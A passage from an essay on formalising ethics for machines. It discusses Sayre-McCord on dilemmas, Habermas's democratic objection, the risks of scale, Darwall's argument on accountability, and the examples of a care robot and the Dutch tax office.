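Which change is better depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord observes that the less the word implies, the less dilemmas matter. If an act is wrong whenever it violates some duty, a list of violated duties is enough. If wrongness implies that guilt or blame is appropriate, a program that permits the act omits something, at least for those who think that genuine dilemmas exist. Sayre-McCord argues that they don't, and for anyone who agrees, the proof describes an advantage of scoring methods.

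### Who chooses the formalism

Even if ethics can be codified, there is a political objection to doing so. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that moral norms should come from a discussion in which everyone affected can take part on equal terms and only the better argument counts. Formal ethics makes such a discussion harder, because people who can't read the formulas can't easily challenge them, and the people who choose the formalism decide which considerations it can express. In the study of Reddit disputes, for example, no commenter could make consent count, because the researchers had not included it among the four factors.

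Scale makes the imbalance worse. If a million cars run the same program, one software update changes how all of them behave around pedestrians, and the company may keep the details secret. People who follow a machine's moral advice may also lose practice in working out why something is wrong, which they need to be able to do to challenge that advice.

Defenders of formalisation usually reply that explicit structures are easier to contest than hidden ones. A company that refuses to formalise its ethics still makes moral choices in its designs and training data, but outsiders have no stated rule to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Stephen Darwall, who thinks people can hold one another accountable only if they can state their principles publicly. Particularists answer that people can hold one another accountable by discussing the reasons in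 each case, without general principles.

The reply is right about the comparison with hidden choices, but it assumes that the people affected can see the structure, understand it and get it changed. The parents whom the Dutch tax office accused gained nothing from its checklists being explicit. A hospital using a care robot could publish the robot's graph in ordinary sentences, with the weight of each reason, and let patients propose new facts as well as different weights. If it published only the formulas, or allowed changes only to the weights, the people who chose the vocabulary would keep most of their power.
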